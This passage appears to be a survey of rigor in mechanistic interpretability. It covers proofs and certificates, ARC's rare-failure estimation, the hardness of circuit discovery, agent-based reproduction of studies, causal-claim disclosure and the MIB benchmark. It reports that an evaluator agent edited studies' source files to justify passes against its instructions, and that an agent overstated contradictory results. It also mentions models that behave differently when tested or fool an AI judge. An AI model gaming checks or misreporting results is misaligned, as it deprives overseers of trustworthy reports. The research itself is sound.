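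The coset explanation certified 0% for every network. The researchers who proposed it had supported it with causal interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation can't be right and got results in the same direction, so the interventions were weak evidence. But Wu and colleagues accept that a bound of 0% isn't strong evidence against an explanation either. The coset explanation contains true observations, and someone might turn it into a better proof. Translating an informal explanation into a computation takes judgement, and a good explanation can yield a poor bound if it is translated badly.

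### Certificates for larger transformers

None of these networks is a language model. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale, and they think this depends on whether interpretability can. Later projects have mostly sought narrower guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes replacing the blocks of a transformer one at a time with simpler versions, each with a certificate that bounds its error. It presents this as a middle ground, because verification tools often don't scale to modern language models and their results are hard to relate to circuits.

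A proof about the whole model has to combine the certificates for single blocks, and their errors can compound. Suppose each of 12 blocks adds an error of 0.01 and might double any error it receives. The worst-case total is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41, which is far too large to be informative. A useful bound would need evidence that the blocks don't amplify errors this much.

Another way to shrink the guarantee is to limit the inputs it covers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes an observation about attention on a single input and certifies that it holds for a bounded set of small changes to that input. For example, the method can certify that the same few tokens keep receiving the most attention, or set limits on how spread out the attention is. It tracks the whole set of possible activations through each layer and preserves some constraints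 exactly, such as that attention weights sum to 1. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest a different response to compounding errors, replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that are right in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their project, has pursued this idea for several years. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of estimating a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone points out a relation.

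Suppose a network gives a certain output only when neurons A and B are both active, and each is active on 10% of inputs. With no other information, the estimate is that both are active on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of inputs. If someone then shows from the weights that both neurons respond to the same word, so that B is active on 80% of the inputs that activate A, the estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. Either estimate may be wrong, and a further argument could change it. A proof would instead have to start from the fact that the overlap can be anywhere between 0% and 10% of inputs.

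The difficulty is deciding which arguments should count. For instance, someone could bias an estimate upwards by mentioning only the correlations that raise it. The main problem Christiano and colleagues leave open is finding an estimator that formalises the valid uses of this reasoning without accepting spurious ones.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of very rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a model whose output is catastrophic if three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about 3 million.

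### Matching random sampling

ARC's current goal is a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for every network design there should be an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling, provided that it gets a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description. The estimator may use about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

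average of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

which is the accuracy that 1/ε² random samples would give. For ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 runs.

If the estimator had to answer only one question, the "explanation" could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, which acts as a context. The estimates must be good on average over random contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

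The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, it may never treat the inputs it has examined as representative of the rest. Suppose a network's structure gives reason to expect an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs tested out of 2ⁿ. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation of the 1s that would extend to other inputs. This suits ARC's purpose, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

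The best results so far concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates an MLP's average output from its weights alone. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and other cumulants layer by layer. In tests on MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

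Random networks are the easy case because they have no learned structure to explain. The method's estimates also break down as the number of layers grows, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve the method. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists at least $100,000 in prizes, again for random MLPs.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that to handle trained networks, ARC still needs a way to detect structure as training creates it and pass it to the estimator in a usable form. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

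According to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The definition would be unusual because only an algorithm has to read the explanations, which ARC expects to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. A developer could learn from such an explanation how often a model will fail, but probably not why. That might be enough for safety, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants to know what the model represents.

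### The cost of finding a circuit

Both programmes require someone to find the explanation first. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find one. They treated common requests, such as "find a small circuit that reproduces this output", as computational problems on multilayer perceptrons and classified them by how the required computation grows with the size of the network.

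Many of the requests are intractable. For example, it is NP-hard to find a circuit of at most a given size that is sufficient for one input, meaning that it gives the same output as the full network when everything else is removed. No algorithm can do this quickly for every network unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists doubt. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it, but components can back each other up, so testing them one at a time doesn't reveal which combinations will work. Finding a circuit that is sufficient for every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate can require a search through all the inputs. Related requests, such as finding a small set of components whose removal or patching changes the output, are also intractable.

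Relaxing these problems generally doesn't make them much easier. Many remain intractable even when features of the network or the circuit, such as the number of layers, are small. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that, for several of the problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of components of the smallest one, or within a fixed ratio of its size. Algorithms that only have to succeed with high probability are similarly limited.

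Some less demanding problems are tractable. One is to find the neurons that are active above a threshold on every input in one set and on none in another, which only requires running the inputs and checking the activations. Another is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works but contains at least one component that it can't do without. If components are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. A binary search finds such a point quickly, in about eight tests for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

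The result is much weaker than a minimal circuit. It guarantees one necessary component, and all the others may be unnecessary. It also depends on the order in which components are removed, as in the "A or B" network.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case: it rules out a fast method that succeeds on every possible network, including those built to be difficult. Trained networks may be much easier, just as modern solvers handle many large logic problems from industry although the general problem is NP-hard. Exhaustive search can also find some small circuits. A computer can test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but not the roughly 10²⁸ sets of 26 heads. The theorems therefore show that no fast discovery method can guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network, but not that circuit discovery fails on language models. Showing that a method works on trained networks requires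 evidence or some property that those networks share, and nobody has yet identified a property that would make the hard problems easy.

Worst cases might also matter more in safety than elsewhere. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. The Alignment Research Center concludes that if a model's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, which is one reason it wants to watch networks during training. It is unknown whether ordinary training ever produces such weights.

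### What to prove, and for which inputs

The best argument for demanding proofs comes from the coset explanation. Interventions supported it, and it correctly described individual neurons, but an attempt to prove something with it showed how much it left unexplained. A proof over a stated, bounded domain also removes doubt about unseen inputs. Gross and colleagues' theorem, for example, covers every list the network can receive.

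Language models have no such convenient domain. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁷⁰ prompts of 15 tokens. Restricting the domain to, for example, the templates of the IOI task, with 15 templates, 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, leaves only about 59 million prompts. Researchers could run all of these and get GPT-2 small's exact accuracy on them without an explanation. A proof from an explanation is worthwhile when the domain is too large to enumerate and the mechanism is simple enough to summarise, as with lists of 20 numbers. The neighbourhoods that Zhang and colleagues consider can contain far too many inputs to enumerate, but a paraphrase of the original prompt may well fall outside them.

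A proof also needs a precise definition of the property to be proved. "Outputs the largest number" takes one line to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of an honest answer or a harmless plan, and a proof about a flawed definition would give false confidence. The Alignment Research Center proposes having another AI system judge whether an output is catastrophic and estimating how often it would flag one. It warns that a model smarter than the judge could learn to fool it. Better proof techniques wouldn't fix this, because even a perfect bound on how often the judge flags outputs wouldn't cover catastrophes the judge can't recognise.

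Researchers who claim a complete explanation of a small network can reasonably be expected to provide a proof, since one is feasible to compute. Requiring proofs for language models would currently rule out every explanation researchers have, including those that make correct and useful predictions. Narrower properties are more promising for language models. For example, the claim that an attention head always attends to the earlier copy of a repeated name, over a stated set of prompts, doesn't require a definition of honesty, and a single counterexample would refute it.

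## Re-running published studies and stating their assumptions

Claims about language models rarely come with a proof, so they are only as credible as the studies behind them. Peer reviewers read the paper but seldom run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run the code of 30 interpretability studies to see what reviewers miss.

### Repeating, replicating and generalising

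A result can be repeatable without being replicable, or replicable without generalising. Repeating a computation means running the same code on the same data and getting the same number. Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with new prompts or a new random seed, as in the bootstrap tests of circuits in GPT-2 and Llama. Generalising it means finding the same thing in another model. If a circuit is present in GPT-2 small but absent from Llama, the original finding isn't necessarily wrong, unless the paper made a claim about language models in general.

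Replication can be a matter of degree. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes the circuit found on one version of a task and measures how much faithfulness it loses on another version:

loss = f(Cⁱ, Dⁱ) − f(Cⁱ, Dʲ)

where Cⁱ is the circuit found on version i, Dⁱ and Dʲ are test prompts for the two versions, and f is faithfulness.

### How the agents checked the studies

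Only ten of the 30 studies were published work by people. They include the paper on ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in GPT models, and a study of how language models track the beliefs of characters in a story. An AI agent produced the other 20. In half of these, it tried to rediscover known results, such as the IOI circuit, and in the other half it worked on open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

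The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no items:

1. Compare the stated conclusions with the recorded results, and the plan with the code.
2. Run the code block by block and note crashes, wrong calculations and redundant code.
3. In a fresh session, without access to the report, redo the experiment from the plan and the code.
4. Have another agent compare the new results with the original ones. Numbers must agree to within 5%, and the conclusions must match.
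5. Look for a new input and a new model on which the finding holds, with up to three attempts. One successful example is enough.

Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed each time.

### What failed

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures overstate the problems because there are about ten reproducibility items, one of them penalises repeated code, and many of the crashes in agent-written code were errors that the agent fixed a few blocks later. The published studies passed 78.9% of the individual checks, and the agent-written ones passed about 75%.

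The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars or significance tests. All 20 agent-written studies and four of the ten published ones failed this item.

Some failures were more serious. The repository for a published method of erasing concepts from a model had no code for the paper's probing analysis or its test against attacks. In the study of characters' beliefs, one notebook file was invalid and wouldn't open. Nobody can repeat those experiments from the released files, though this doesn't show that the results are wrong. In the agent's attempt at the IOI task, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. The agent nevertheless concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer from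 its training data.

Another agent-written study looked for the circuit that completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's. The code used only the first 20 examples, a limit missing from the report, so running it unchanged would presumably give 0.66 again. When the evaluator followed the written instructions and used the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. The study failed the 5% test because the two values differed by 9%.

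The undisclosed choice of 20 examples is a fault, but the 5% rule is a poor way to detect a failed replication. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, a value of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85. The other value, 0.72, is well within that interval, and the two circuits also overlapped. The rule would be more useful if the permitted difference depended on sample size.

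Only published studies failed to generalise, partly because their demonstration code often works with only one type of model. The passes are weak evidence of generalisation, because in some cases the evaluator checked only that the early layers of another model had a similar function, which the human experts considered insufficient.

### How reliable the evaluator was

Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists by hand, with one author per study. They agreed with the agent on 86.4% of items for the rediscovery tasks and 80.5% for the other two groups. Chance accounts for much of this agreement, since two raters who each pass three quarters of the items at random will agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%.

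The agent found 67 of the 87 problems the human experts found, plus 51 they missed. The experts gave its reports more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, but no outsider checked the extra problems. Fresh sessions of the same model also ran the replications, so they may miss the same kinds of errors as the agent that wrote the study.

The agent also tended to avoid giving bad marks. In early runs it sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this, but it still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. The evaluator still needed to run the code. Versions that could only read agreed with the experts about 45% of the time, mainly because they gave too many items failing marks.

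A failure reported by such an agent is usually easy to confirm, since anyone can try to open the broken notebook, but a pass deserves less trust. The agent took about an hour for a published repository, compared with 3.35 hours for a person, so journals and conferences could use it as a first screen.

### Five requirements for causal claims

Even if the code runs and the numbers match, the conclusion may not follow from them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability papers often report a good score as if it established a cause. The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% is such a score. Concluding that this circuit is the mechanism takes further assumptions, for example that no other route through the network could do the same job. Economists routinely state assumptions of this kind, and Lin and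 Liu want interpretability researchers to do so too. A paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
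5. discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

A review of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing found that none had a section on assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Seven offered no test that could have refuted an assumption, and the other three offered only a partial one. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with caveats.

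A larger survey of 30 papers is much weaker evidence. Its main result is that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. The survey counted either 19 or 26 papers that gave a score in place of an argument, depending on how it resolved disagreements. The two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

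### The IOI claim rewritten

Lin and Liu use the IOI paper as their example and name three assumptions that it should have stated. Written out in full, the claim might read:

Path patching and ablation indicate that a circuit of 26 attention heads causes most of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name on sentences from the 15 templates. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that (1) the circuit includes every route that contributes to the preference, (2) patching does not activate routes that are normally idle, and (3) the logit difference adequately measures the behaviour. If (1) or (2) is false, these heads can still produce most of the preference, but other heads may be able to produce it too.

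In the original paper, the worst cases in the completeness tests already count against (1), the backup heads count against (2), and the logit difference compares only the two names, which limits (3).

Lin and Liu are therefore too harsh when they write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with parallel pathways, and when they record no attempt at falsification. The original paper reported the problems but left readers to work out from several experiments how they limit the main claim. The rewritten version states those limits in one place.

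### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues approach the same problem by looking at the type of evidence. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, in which evidence at one level doesn't establish claims at the next. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: a layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
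| Interventional: replacing the activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a given change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | It would work on other prompts |

A common overstatement starts from steering. Suppose researchers add a vector v to an activation h, and

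p(refusal | do(h := h + αv))

rises as α grows. This is good interventional evidence that v can be used to control refusal. If they then write that the model "has a refusal variable", they are claiming that the model itself uses v to decide. But v may combine several concepts, or it may work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. The stronger claim would need evidence that v has the same effect on other kinds of prompts, that it leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and that it interacts with the rest of the computation as the hypothesis predicts.

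In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They attribute this gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

The paper also calls counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. This is true of claims in human terms, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", because nobody knows exactly which activations to change. But the paper is too pessimistic about claims that specify the prompt and the change in activations, because a researcher can test them by running the same prompt again with that change made.

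### A shared benchmark

Papers that test their methods on different tasks with different scores are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks and prompt pairs for patching, and a private test set. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and the models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. One track compares methods that find circuits, and the other compares methods that locate a variable of a hypothesised algorithm. The second track also includes a task about the attributes of cities.

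For circuits, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, and gets two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

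CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well the circuits do the task, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, and 0 is best. If every circuit matched the model exactly, CPR would be 1 and CMD 0. If every circuit had f = 1.5, CPR would improve to 1.5 while CMD worsened to 0.5.

The table gives CMD for some methods on IOI in two models. Its last column shows how often a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of a known circuit above an edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The results in that column come from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement the circuit.

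| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CMD | Known circuit, ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Isolating path effects | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

The method in the last row, by Brunello and others, comes from a competition on the benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. It scores whole paths through the network instead of single edges. The private test set uses names that don't occur in the training data, so the method's result on GPT-2 small held up on new data. The method didn't generalise to Qwen, where it did only a little better than random. Qwen itself isn't the cause, since it solves the task 99% of the time and other methods find nearly perfect circuits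 in it.

No method won the competition on both scores, and only three teams entered the circuit track. In the latest comparisons, a method's ranking still depends on the score used. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the recent Matryoshka Attribution has the highest CPR and the worst CMD of the methods compared. Most of its lead in CPR comes from circuits that outscore the full model. Such circuits may be useful for improving performance, but they are poor descriptions of what the model does.

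In the track for variables, distributed alignment search did best and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. For the variable that records the position of the right answer in Llama's multiple-choice task, the average interchange-intervention accuracy across layers was 77% for distributed alignment search, 66% for neurons and 58% for SAE features. One team then added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search, which raised Llama's score on the variable for a city's country from 58% to 70%. The organisers warn that a non-linear map may learn the variable itself, as in the non-linear representation dilemma.

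### No answer key for real models

Every method scored poorly on the carry variable in the addition task. The best layer in Llama reached 65%, and Gemma's results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the methods missed the variable or the models don't have it. The same uncertainty affects the whole benchmark, because nobody knows the correct explanation of a real language model.

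Faithfulness is an imperfect substitute for that knowledge. In the table, exact patching ties for the best score on GPT-2 small, yet it ranks the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. The poor ranking may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also used models with known circuits, and found that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness even when both have the same size and come from the same method.

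Some researchers instead test discovery methods against circuits published by human analysts. *MechRL* (2026) takes recovery of these circuits' components as a sign that its method has captured the real mechanism. But when *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six discovery algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small, one returned a circuit with a perfect ablation score of 1.000 whose top heads included none of the heads in the published circuit. The circuit that overlapped most with the published one had an ablation score of only 0.217. The first algorithm may have found a genuine alternative, or it may have exploited the way the score is calculated. Comparing its circuit with the published one can't settle this, because the published circuit isn't known to be complete or unique.

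Models with built-in circuits are the only ones whose true circuits are known, so a method that fails on them has a serious problem. But these models are small and may be organised differently from models that learn freely, so success on them is weaker evidence that a method works on Llama.

### The cost of strict rules

Strict reporting rules could slow down exploratory work, because researchers often don't know which assumptions matter until they have run the experiments. For example, nobody could have listed the backup heads' behaviour as a concern before ablation revealed it. Some also see interpretability as engineering, where a tool that works needs no theory of causes. Lin and Liu discuss the objections that formal disclosure is premature and that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. They reply that the rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, and that reviewers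 should look for substance.

The reply leaves a loophole, because an author can replace "causes" with "is involved in", skip the section on assumptions and still expect readers to take the claim causally. Reviewers would also have trouble enforcing the rule if they disagreed about what counts as disclosure as often as the survey's two coders did. Checklists may also narrow attention, since Bai and colleagues noticed that their evaluator found more problems without one.

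These are good reasons not to impose all five requirements on every paper. Researchers doing exploratory work can reasonably present a circuit as a hypothesis and leave the testing to others. They should still release code that runs and report how many examples they used, which takes little effort and would have prevented the confusion over the acronyms. All five requirements are appropriate when someone relies on the claim, for instance when a developer cites a mechanism as evidence that a model is safe to release.
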